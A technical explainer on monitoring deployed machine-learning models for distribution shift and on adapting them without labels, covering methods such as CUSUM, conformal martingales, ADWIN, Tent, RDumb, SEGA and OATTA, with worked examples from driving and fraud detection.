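Suppose software reduces each frame to one number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions, and a change raises the mean to 1. For normal distributions, the logarithm for a reading x simplifies to x − 0.5. Readings of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.6 contribute −0.2, −1.3 and 0.1, so the score goes 0, 0, 0.1. If the next readings are 1.4, 0.7 and 1.9, it climbs to 1.0, 1.2 and 2.6. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would build up a large negative score, which the readings after a real change would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

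Each frame contributes −0.5 on average before the change and +0.5 after it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that the average gain after the change equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much f₁ differs from f₀. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate of α per frame, they give

h = |log α| and delay ≈ |log α| / D.

The inverse of α is the average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing changes. At 30 frames a second, an hour contains 108,000 frames, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.6. The table gives the results for a shift of one standard deviation, where D is 0.5.

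| Average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Detection delay | Distance at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.6 | 23 frames (0.8 seconds) | 23 metres |
| 1,000 hours | 18.5 | 37 frames (1.2 seconds) | 37 metres |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 14 frames to the delay, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the run length. These figures are first-order estimates for independent frames, and they become more accurate as false alarms become rarer.

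Small shifts take far longer to detect. For a shift of d standard deviations, D is d²/2, so with one false alarm an hour, a shift of 0.1 takes about 2,300 frames, or 77 seconds, to detect. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of this size after 500 readings, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112. The formula gives an average delay of 400 readings for a threshold of 2, but it is crude at such low thresholds, and a single run can be faster than average by chance.

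A simpler method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds a set limit. For one false alarm an hour, the limit would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations. After a shift of one standard deviation, only about one frame in 1,900 exceeds that limit, so the average delay is over a minute. After a shift of four standard deviations, the average delay is under three frames, slightly shorter than for a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation. A single-frame threshold is therefore adequate for a large change such as a tunnel exit, but CUSUM is more useful when each frame looks only slightly unusual.

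*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate if the readings are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. The paper calls that assumption extremely oversimplified in practice. If an engineer designs the detector for a rise of one standard deviation and the real rise is half that, each reading adds an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the score, which then has no upward trend. If the mean falls instead, the score stays near zero. Detecting both a tunnel's entrance and its exit from brightness therefore takes two CUSUMs, one for drops and one for rises.

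Consecutive video frames strongly violate the assumption of independence. As an extreme case, suppose the score keeps its value for ten frames before taking a new one. A single unusual value then counts ten times. A value of 1.66, which a normal distribution exceeds about 5% of the time, adds 10 × (1.66 − 0.5) = 11.6, enough to trigger an alarm by itself. A detector that should give one false alarm an hour would instead give one at least every seven seconds on average.

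The engineer could restore independence in this example by using only every tenth frame. With three readings a second, the threshold for one false alarm an hour falls to 9.3, but the delay is 19 readings, or 6.2 seconds. The car would travel 186 metres in that time instead of 23. The engineer could instead predict each frame's score from the frames before it and monitor the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. But a sudden jump may produce one large error and then almost none, because the prediction adjusts to the new level.

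### Betting against an unchanged stream

An operator can rarely specify f₁, the distribution after a change, in advance, and a whole image has no simple distribution like that of a brightness score. Conformal test martingales don't require knowing the distribution before or after the change. They compare each input with earlier ones and assume only that the inputs are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

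Software first measures how strange each new input is, for example by its distance from the nearest earlier one. The p-value is roughly the share of inputs so far that are at least as strange. In an unchanged stream, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software then places imaginary bets that small p-values will come up too often. One simple strategy starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

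1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the capital from 1 to 125. When p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the capital does not grow on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that, by Doob's inequality, the chance that such a capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the run lasts. CUSUM keeps the average time between false alarms long, but a false alarm is practically certain if it runs for long enough.

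Luo and colleagues replace the measure of strangeness with a small neural network. It receives two images in random order, one from before deployment and one new, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. After n predictions, of which S are correct, the martingale is

M = eˢ / ((1 + e) / 2)ⁿ.

Each correct prediction multiplies M by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so 13 correct predictions in a row raise M from 1 to more than 100. The network keeps training on the incoming images, so it can learn the signs of a change that nobody foresaw.

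The researchers tested this in a flight simulator, with an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They collected 1,000 taxi runs at different times of day and took one random image from each. The detector started with morning and afternoon images and then received evening images in order. They compared it with a conformal martingale on the images themselves and one on features from a pre-trained network, over 100 trials each:

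| Method | Average number of runs before an alarm | Trials with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 |
| Conformal martingale, images | 161.18 | 34 |
| Conformal martingale, network features | 37.44 | 1 |

In 300 further trials without a shift, recency prediction gave two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%. Another test used a floating robot that docked repeatedly with a visual target. After each docking, a white strip covered a little more of the target. Recency prediction raised an alarm at the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed at the 30th. Neither conformal martingale gave a warning before the failure.

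Each step in these results is a whole taxi run or docking attempt, not a video frame, so 14 steps means 14 taxi runs. The researchers use one image per run because images from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. They say the method is not meant to trigger a safety intervention during a run. It could still help detect a rapid change across a fleet. If 20 aircraft taxi at the same airport in the same fading light, one round provides enough runs for an alarm.

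A quiet period before the change would also lengthen the delay. In an unchanged stream, the predictions are no better than coin flips, so M typically shrinks by about 11% a step and falls to about six millionths after 100 steps. The detector then needs 44 correct predictions in a row for M to reach 100, instead of 13. The evening test had no quiet period. An operator can avoid this delay by restarting the martingale at intervals, but each restart adds its own 1% chance of a false alarm. The formula can also miss weak shifts, because M tends to shrink if the network picks the newer image less than 62% of the time.

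### Comparing batches of outputs

A two-sample test takes a batch of recent inputs and a batch from before deployment, and calculates how likely so large a difference would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

If 20% of daytime frames but 90% of recent ones have a brightness below 0.3, the gap at that brightness is 0.7. With enough frames in each batch, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

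An image has thousands of pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of condensing images before testing for a shift. They altered test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by adding noise, rotating and shifting the pictures or removing examples of one label. The best method used the classifier's softmax probabilities. For ten labels, it runs ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, each at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

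With 100 new images, this method detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for tests on the raw pixels. With 10,000 images it detected 79%. It detected 54% of large shifts with just 20 images, but only 14% of small shifts with 100 images and 54% with 10,000. Removing examples of one digit or object, a form of label shift, was especially hard to detect from small batches. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and the method caught 25% of them with 100 images.

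An operator can add this kind of test to an existing classifier without retraining it. A hundred consecutive video frames arrive in 3.3 seconds, show nearly the same scene and contain much less information than a hundred separate photographs, so the sample sizes can't be treated as frame counts. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlation between neighbouring time steps as an open problem.

Repeating the test causes a further problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and software runs one independent test a second, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute is

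1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, point out that overlapping windows make the calculation even harder, since each test reuses most of the data from the one before. Their earlier detector had this weakness. It measured how far the network's internal features moved between consecutive batches of images, kept the last 40 measurements, and repeatedly tested the older 20 against the newer 20.

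Their replacement, a change-point model, splits the whole history at every point where the change could have begun, runs a two-sample test on the two parts each time and keeps the split with the largest difference. The alarm threshold rises over time to keep the chance of a first false alarm the same at each step. The method also estimates when the change started, which can help an engineer match it to a software release. Ackerman and colleagues note that one false alarm per 100 observations may be too many to be useful, and that an operator might need a rate as low as one per 5,000. For a camera that produces 30 frames a second, even one per 5,000 frames would mean a false alarm about every three minutes.

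### Monitoring errors when labels arrive

Labels let a team measure errors directly and so detect harmful concept shifts, but they arrive after a delay. Instacart's shoppers supply a label within hours, while a shop may not learn that an order was fraudulent until weeks later.

An operator who monitors the error rate has to decide how much history to use. A short window reacts quickly but fluctuates, and a long one dilutes new errors with old successes. ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, chooses the length from the data. It keeps a window of recent results and considers different ways to cut it into an older and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than a limit ε, it discards the older part. In its basic form the limit is

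ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the accepted chance of a false cut at any one step. The formula assumes independent results.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 results with an error rate of 10%, the rate jumps to 30%, and δ is 1%. After 200 new results, m is 167 and the limit is 0.198, just below the difference of 0.2, so ADWIN drops the old results. If the rate had risen only to 20%, ADWIN would have needed about 2,400 new results. That many labels could arrive quickly at Instacart's scale, but a hospital checking whether its sepsis alerts are still accurate might wait months, because few patients develop sepsis.

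### Detecting harm instead of change

A model can tolerate many changes in its inputs, so an operator who has to investigate or retrain after every alarm would prefer alarms only for harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's average loss since deployment exceeds its normal loss by more than a chosen tolerance. For a classifier, the average loss can be the error rate.

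They build on a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the live error exceeds a cautious high estimate of the normal error plus the tolerance. Take a fraud model that got 5% of 10,000 test orders wrong. At 97.5% confidence, the allowance for chance is

√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) = 1.4 percentage points,

so the high estimate of the normal error is 6.4%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the low estimate of the live error exceeds 11.4%. With only 500 test orders the allowance would be 6.1 points, and the live error would have to rise further. The low estimate remains valid however often the operator checks it, which avoids the problem of repeated tests. Both allowances together limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

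Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of true labels this requires by having a second model label the rest. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the fraud model is wrong on 8% of an hour's 2,000 orders. Staff check a random 100 of the 2,000 and find an error rate of 15%, whereas the second model's labels for the same 100 imply 9%. The second model's labels understate the error rate by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the hour is 8% + 6% = 14%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor one saves few labels. In tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, the researchers report earlier and more accurate detection than with existing methods.

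The definition of harm is a bad fit for abrupt changes, however, because it averages over the whole time since deployment. If the fraud model has run for 1,000 hours with an error rate of 5% and the rate then jumps to 30%, the average passes 10% only after another 250 hours:

(1,000 × 5% + 250 × 30%) / 1,250 = 10%.

Even an operator with every label would wait that long. Restarting the average each day would shorten the delay, but the limit on false alarms would then apply to each day separately.

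Some methods try to detect harm without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises one by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), who train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors and monitor those estimates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead describes a monitor that draws alternative versions of the deployed model's last layer that are plausible given the training data, and looks for ones that strongly disagree with the deployed model on live inputs. If versions that fit the training data equally well disagree on the new inputs, the training data did not determine the right answers for those inputs. The operator sets the false alarm rate in advance.

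The limit on unlabelled data also applies to these methods, so their guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. The disagreement monitor needs assumptions about how the inputs changed and how labels relate to them. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free guarantees also depend on the deployed model's calibration, which is difficult to verify, and that such methods typically need many samples. The driving tests in *SHIFT* support the concern about calibration. The network's calibration was far worse at night than on a clear day, so an error estimate based on its confidence would have been less reliable at night, when an operator most needed it.

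Prinster and colleagues introduced another approach, weighted conformal test martingales, in 2025. According to the 2026 summary, these adapt to a mild covariate shift without raising an alarm, but still raise one for a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. They also indicate which of the two occurred, though this diagnosis ultimately requires labels.

The cause of a shift affects how much harm it does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the data. Suppose the average customer age in a shop's records falls from 40 to 30. The shop may have attracted younger customers, or a software fault may have replaced a quarter of the ages with zero, since 0.75 × 40 = 30. Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed change on older data with known labels. An engineer could give young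 customers more weight in one copy of the old data, set a quarter of the ages to zero in another, and measure the model's accuracy on each. The results would also show how much accuracy the shop could recover by repairing the fault.

In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current accuracy and of the benefit of a repair. But old labels reflect the old relation between inputs and labels, so if young customers have also changed what they buy, the reproduced data will not include that change.

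### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

*Failing Loudly* describes two harmless shifts. The first was in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The researchers trained a classifier on views from 0 to 175 degrees and then gave it views from 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The researchers also detected a shift, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which had been treated as random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

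A larger sample makes alarms about unimportant changes more likely, because it allows a test to detect smaller differences. A busy website can collect a million inputs in an hour, enough to make almost any difference between Monday and Tuesday statistically significant. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not how much the change matters.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling a few well-chosen inputs after an alarm. They train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then have someone label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took roughly 10 to 100 labels per 10,000 images. A shop could label that many in an afternoon, but a car has no one to label its inputs while it is driving.

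This check begins only after an alarm, so it misses harmful changes that don't trigger one. The Zeus car's misread traffic light is a likely example. If the light filled 20 by 20 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, it made up about 0.02% of the picture. Over-exposing it would hardly have changed the average brightness, and a monitor that compares whole frames would have measured a much larger change from the tunnel than from the light. An engineer could monitor the region around the light separately, since a map or the detector can supply its position. Even that would not detect a reversed lane, because every pixel is the same as before.

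## Adapting a model without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model from its unlabelled inputs while it runs, whereas a drift alarm leaves the model unchanged. Niu and colleagues survey methods that change the normalisation layers, small add-on sets of weights called adapters, the input itself or every weight in the network. Without labels, each method needs another signal to judge which changes are improvements, and most failures occur because that signal is wrong.

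### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The simplest method needs no training. In the earlier dark-frame example, a layer with statistics from daylight left a dark frame with 12% of its usual contrast. The layer can use the mean of the new frames instead, or blend it with the stored one:

μ = (1 − w) μ_stored + w μ_new,

with the same weights for the variance σ². Schneider and colleagues set w to n / (n + N), where n is the number of new images and N is the number of images that the stored statistics count for. If N is 16, one new frame gets a weight of 6% and a batch of 16 gets 50%. On ImageNet-C, re-estimating the statistics from the damaged images lowered ResNet-50's average corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2.

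In a stream, software can keep a running average of the statistics that takes 10% from each new batch. The old statistics have a weight of 0.9ᵏ after k batches, which first falls below 10% after 22 batches. At 16 frames per batch and 30 frames per second, 22 batches take almost 12 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 352 metres in that time, more than four times the length of the tunnel passages in London, Ontario.

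Even then, the layer has not recovered. The daylight variance in the example is 69 times the dark one, so the remaining 9.8% still dominates the average. The blended spread is

√(0.098 × 0.25² + 0.902 × 0.03²) = 0.083,

and the dark frame comes out with 0.03 / 0.083 = 36% of its usual contrast. Reaching 90% takes 54 batches. The change from dark to daylight is easier, and 16 batches bring the contrast to within about 11% of normal.

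Using only the current batch avoids this lag, but a batch can span the change. If half its frames are daylight and half are dark, the combined mean is 0.25 and the spread is 0.27, because the gap between the two groups adds to the variance. Normalizing with these values is worse for every frame in the batch than keeping the old stored statistics. The dark frames keep 11% of their contrast, slightly less than with the stored statistics, and the daylight frames, which the stored statistics handled correctly, come out with a mean of +0.75 instead of 0.

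Re-estimation also assumes that a change in the average should be removed, but in hospital data that change may be clinically important. Suppose a model normalises heart rates with a stored mean of 80 and a spread of 15. During a surge of sicker patients, the ward's mean rises to 95 while the spread stays the same. A patient with a heart rate of 110 scores +2 with the stored statistics but only +1 with the new ones, because the score is now relative to a sicker ward.

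### Statistics from a skewed batch

A batch of images can cause the same problem if most of them show one kind of object. For example, if a network channel responds strongly to trucks, subtracting its mean over a mixed batch leaves trucks with high values and everything else with low ones. If the batch contains only trucks, subtracting the mean removes most of the response that identifies them.

Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026), in *GoTTA be Diverse*, measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C to small photographs, each with one of ten labels. The stream went through the kinds of damage in turn, and a few labels dominated each batch. An unadapted network classified 56.5% of the images correctly. Re-estimating the statistics from each batch reduced this to 24.8%.

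The remedy they studied is a memory, a small store of recent images from which the network calculates its statistics. The table gives the accuracy with several rules for filling it:

| Images in memory | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the stream so far | 30.6% | 50.5% | 64.9% |
| Most recent images | not reported | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Balanced across predicted labels | 62.9% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
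| Balanced and varied | 52.4% | 76.1% | 76.5% |

The last rule rejects an image if the network's output for it is almost identical to the output for a stored image with the same predicted label. Alhuwaider and colleagues emphasise the variety this creates, but it contributed only part of the gain. Keeping the 32 most recent images already reached 72.6%, and with 64 images the variety rule had no advantage over balancing alone. The random sample probably did worst because it kept images from earlier kinds of damage, which are out of date after an abrupt change.

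The benefit is less certain on video. On a set of video clips, re-estimating the statistics gave 2.2% accuracy without a memory and 8.9% with the best memory. RoTTA, a more elaborate adaptation method, reached 5.1% without a memory and 34.2% with the variety rule. The comparison did not include an unadapted network, so it does not show whether adapting helped.

### Tent and the model's own confidence

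After normalising a value, a layer applies its learned scale γ and offset β:

output = γz + β.

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts these two numbers in every normalisation layer and leaves all other weights alone. Its training signal is the entropy of the network's output probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A 70/30 split between two labels has an entropy of 0.61, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. For each batch, Tent calculates how small changes in γ and β would affect the average entropy, then adjusts both to lower it.

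Adapting a model without labels can work because confident predictions are more often right than unsure ones. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent improved accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, by an average of 14.7 percentage points. The images arrived in random order, and each kind of damage stayed fixed.

Zhou and colleagues then rearranged the stream so that images with the same label arrived in longer and longer runs. They also measured whether each entropy step was a step towards the right answers. Their measure, called alignment, is

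α = ⟨∇H, ∇L⟩ / ‖∇L‖²,

where ∇H is the direction in which entropy rises fastest and ∇L is the direction in which the loss on the true labels does. If α is positive, lowering the entropy also lowers the true loss. If it is negative, each step makes the network worse.

| Order of the images | Alignment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Kinds of damage on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
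| Random | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Slight runs | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Longer runs | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Longest runs | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

The images were equally damaged in every row of the table, so their order alone turned a large gain into a large loss. Video is ordered more like the bottom rows than the top ones. An operator could not have used α to predict this change, because calculating α requires the true labels.

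### How a network collapses

The loss has a simple cause. With two labels, let g be the gap between their scores and p the probability of the leading one. The entropy then changes with the gap at a rate of

dH/dg = −g p (1 − p).

When the gap between two labels' scores is positive, the derivative of entropy with respect to that gap is negative, so a step that lowers entropy always widens the gap. The step therefore favours the label already ahead, whether it is right or wrong.

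Suppose a car waits in a tunnel behind a truck, and its classifier labels the truck "bus" with a probability of 70%. The next fifteen frames are almost identical, so all sixteen push γ and β in the same direction. Their errors add up, whereas errors about different objects in a varied batch would partly cancel. The probability of "bus" rises to 79%, an increase of 0.5 in the score gap.

The classifier applies the same γ and β to every other input. If the update also raises the bus score by 0.5 for other vehicles, a van that previously got a 60% probability of being a van now gets a 52% probability of being a bus. The van then becomes another training example for "bus", and the next update raises the bus score further. A network that gives every object a 100% probability of being a bus has an entropy of zero, the best possible score under Tent's objective. Average confidence is therefore a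 poor way to detect this failure, since it can rise as the network gets worse.

Tent came close to this end point on the skewed CIFAR-10-C stream. Its accuracy was 14.8%, where guessing would give 10%. Adding a memory of 32 images raised it to 15.7% at best. The better-chosen images had been enough to correct the re-estimated statistics, but they did not stop Tent from training on its own mistakes.

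### Slow teachers and periodic resets

CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues in 2022, tries to make the training signal steadier. It keeps two copies of the network. The student learns from each batch, and the teacher is a running average of the student's weights:

teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student.

In CoTTA, the teacher classifies several altered versions of an image, and the student learns to match the average of the teacher's predictions. A single bad batch barely changes the teacher. CoTTA also resets a small random selection of weights to their original values at each step, which limits how far the network drifts.

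The same averaging slows the response to a real change. With these weights, the old teacher still makes up half of the average after 693 steps, or 23 seconds at one step per frame and 30 frames a second. Averaging also did not protect CoTTA enough on the skewed CIFAR-10-C stream, where its accuracy was 22.4%, less than half that of the unadapted network.

Short tests can miss a collapse that takes thousands of updates to develop. Press, Schneider and colleagues therefore tested adaptation methods on long streams of continually changing image damage in *RDumb* (2023). All but one of the existing methods they tested, including some designed to avoid collapse, eventually did worse than a network that did not adapt. Their own method, also called RDumb, adapts simply and resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals. It matched or beat the more sophisticated methods on every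 benchmark in their tests.

Resets at fixed intervals aren't timed to changes in the stream. If the model is reset every 1,000 frames, a collapse that starts just after a reset can last 33 seconds at 30 frames per second. A reset in the middle of a long tunnel discards adaptations that were helping.

### Adapting to one frame at a time

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEGA, a method that resets the network when its behaviour suggests a problem. SEGA updates the network from single images, so it cannot average out errors over a batch. It blanks out a tenth of each image, then a fifth, and measures how much the entropy of the network's prediction changes at each step. If the entropy goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 1.1, the sensitivity is the average change, 0.3.

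SEGA is based on the idea that a collapsing network relies on brittle cues, so removing a small patch of an image disturbs its predictions more. It keeps a running average of this sensitivity and restores the original weights when the average exceeds seven times its lowest value so far. It also skips updates on roughly the least sensitive fifth of images. Doloriel and colleagues describe the link between sensitivity and collapse as observed, not proven.

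They tested it on a transformer network, using the most heavily damaged images in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. In one version of the stream, the kind of damage changed abruptly every 5,000 images for ImageNet-C and every 10,000 for CIFAR-10-C. In another, the kinds were mixed from image to image. Two earlier methods are SAR, which ignores uncertain predictions and uses entropy to decide when to reset, and M2A, which trains on partly masked images and does not reset. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

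| Method | ImageNet-C, one kind at a time | ImageNet-C, mixed | CIFAR-10-C, one kind at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Tent | 43.8% | not reported | 24.4% |
| SAR | 46.1% | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| M2A | 42.4% | 89.6% | 11.1% |
| RDumb | 40.8% | 41.5% | 15.5% |
| SEGA | 37.1% | 39.7% | 10.8% |

Results on a single stream can be misleading. M2A was nearly the best method on CIFAR-10-C but collapsed when the corruption types in ImageNet-C were mixed. SAR's average also obscures its poor performance on foggy images, where its error was 82.0%, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted network.

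Most of SEGA's advantage came from the resets. Without resets or skipped updates, its error on ImageNet-C was 62.2%, worse than no adaptation. Adding only the resets cut the error to 37.7%, and also skipping updates lowered it by another 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10-C, skipping updates without resets gave an error of 67.0%, more than twice that of the unadapted network.

These results are the most favourable evidence for adapting after abrupt changes. However, the researchers chose SEGA's settings on ImageNet-C, so its CIFAR-10-C result is a fairer test. Each figure also averages thousands of images after a switch, so a model could make many errors in the first few seconds without changing the average much.

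### Charging for computing time

Data in a live stream keeps arriving while a method updates, but most tests give every method as long as it needs. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), Alfarra, Itani and colleagues fed images at a constant rate, so slower methods had fewer images to learn from. Simple, fast methods could then beat more sophisticated ones. For example, SHOT, from 2020, did better than the newer SAR.

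Doloriel and colleagues measured running times but did not penalize slower methods when comparing accuracy. If each time covers 5,000 images, as their counts of network passes suggest, the unadapted network took 9 milliseconds per image, RDumb 17, SAR 33 and SEGA 45. A camera at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so RDumb would keep up easily and SAR only just. SEGA would have to update on about two-thirds of the frames and classify the rest without updating. The published results do not show how much accuracy SEGA would lose by skipping those updates, and its lead over RDumb on ImageNet-C was only 3.7 points.

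Those times are for a network that classifies whole images, running on a data-centre graphics card. A car's computer also has to run detection, tracking and planning in the same 33 milliseconds.

### Using the order of the stream

Runs of similar inputs make Tent adapt poorly, but the order of inputs also helps predict what comes next. An animal in one camera-trap picture is likely to be in the next, and a person rarely goes straight from deep sleep to running. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to correct a model's outputs without changing its weights.

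Their method, OATTA, keeps a table A of how often each label follows each other label, which it learns from the model's own predictions as the stream runs. Before each input, it uses the table and its previous estimate to calculate how likely each label is to come next. It then multiplies these probabilities by the model's output and rescales the results to sum to one:

new estimate ∝ model output × Aᵀ(previous estimate).

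Suppose a traffic light was certainly green in the last frame, and in the table green is followed by green 90% of the time, amber 8% and red 2%. The next frame is washed out, and the classifier misreads it as green 30%, amber 10% and red 60%. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0.27, 0.008 and 0.012. Dividing 0.27 by the sum of all three gives green a corrected probability of 93%, so the answer stays green despite the misread frame.

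Kim and colleagues tested OATTA on five real datasets in their natural order, covering camera traps, body movement, sleep recordings and social-media posts. It raised accuracy by 1.49 percentage points on average. Tent, updated once per input and reset every 100 inputs, gained only 0.45 points on the same data. Tent's gains on shuffled, heavily damaged photographs are far larger, but the 0.45-point gain is probably a better guide to how it performs on an ordinary stream. Combining OATTA with predictions averaged over altered copies of each input raised accuracy by 2.39 points.

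Another test of OATTA used CIFAR-10 photographs rearranged into artificial streams. OATTA gained 6.35 points when each label had a 98% chance of repeating and lost 0.15 points when the order was random. Both figures include a safeguard that reduces the correction when the order does not help predict the outputs. Without the safeguard, OATTA gained 12.23 points on the repetitive stream and lost 3.92 on the random one.

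In one stream, the chance that a label would repeat changed abruptly halfway through, and OATTA still gained 1.05 points overall. The photographs looked the same before and after, so the test covered a sudden change in the order of labels, not in lighting or image quality.

An experiment on damaged photographs is more relevant to a tunnel exit. OATTA helped more when the original model was more accurate, and the trend reached zero benefit at 48.2% accuracy. Below that, too many of the predictions it learned the table from were wrong. The exact figure comes from 15 kinds of damage on one dataset, but a severe shift could easily push a model below it just when the model needs correcting.

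For ten labels, OATTA adds about 700 arithmetic operations to the 3.8 billion of a standard network, while a Tent update roughly triples the computation per input.

### Learning to reconstruct video

Test-time training trains the model on a second task whose answers come from the input itself. In one version, software hides parts of a frame and the network fills them in. The hidden pixels are known, so the software can compute the network's error exactly and update its weights without a label. Researchers hope that learning to reconstruct frames of a dark street will also make the network better at recognising what is in them.

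Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, limit how far this learning can go wrong. They first train a general network, then a separate adapter Δ for each environment, using labels. While the network runs, its weights are

θ = θ₀ + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + … ,

where θ₀ is the general network. Only the mixing weights c change. Every 16 frames, the network reconstructs hidden parts of recent frames, and the software adjusts c to reduce the error. With five environments it has five numbers to learn instead of millions.

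One test used video recorded with camera glasses on a walk through five places on a campus, including a basement and a garage. The task was to outline objects in each frame, scored by Dice, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outlines to 1 for a perfect match. The general network scored 0.302. Averaging the five adapters, which had been trained with labels beforehand, gave 0.410 without any adaptation. Adapting the mixture gave 0.458, and always choosing the right adapter by hand gave 0.475. Averaging alone therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement over the general network that adapting the mixture did.

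The walk changed gradually from place to place. To test abrupt changes, Swinnen and Tuytelaars joined short clips of people performing actions in eight settings. Accuracy was 64.5% for the general network, 66.9% for the average of the adapters and 69.9% with an adapted mixture. But they had to join 60 clips from each setting before switching to the next, because the method could not adapt within a single clip of a few seconds, which is about as long as a passage through a short tunnel.

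The campus score also excluded stretches that no adapter had covered. The method can recognise a familiar condition and switch back to the adapter for it, but the results provide little evidence of how it handles a new one.

### How long recovery takes

Zhou and colleagues define this waiting time formally. The excess error is the gap between the adapting model's loss and the loss it would have if it optimised its label-free objective perfectly. The recovery complexity τ(ε, δ) is the number of steps after a shift until the chance of an excess error above ε falls to δ or less and stays there. It directly measures how long the model takes to recover, unlike an average over the whole stream.

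For methods that learn by small steps from a label-free signal, they prove lower and upper bounds that nearly match. If the signal is well aligned with the true task, recovery takes on the order of

τ ≈ C / (B α² ε) × log((Δ + ε) / ε)

steps, where B is the batch size, α the alignment, Δ the size of the shift and C a penalty for similarity between successive inputs. Halving the alignment quadruples the time. The size of the shift matters much less. With ε = 1, a shift ten times as large, 30 instead of 3, takes only about 2.5 times as long.

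The penalty C can be severe. If the dependence between inputs shrinks by a factor r with each step, then

C = 1 + 4√r / (1 − √r).

A batch of 16 images is equivalent to about three independent images when r = 0.25 (C = 5), but to less than half an image when r = 0.81 (C = 37).

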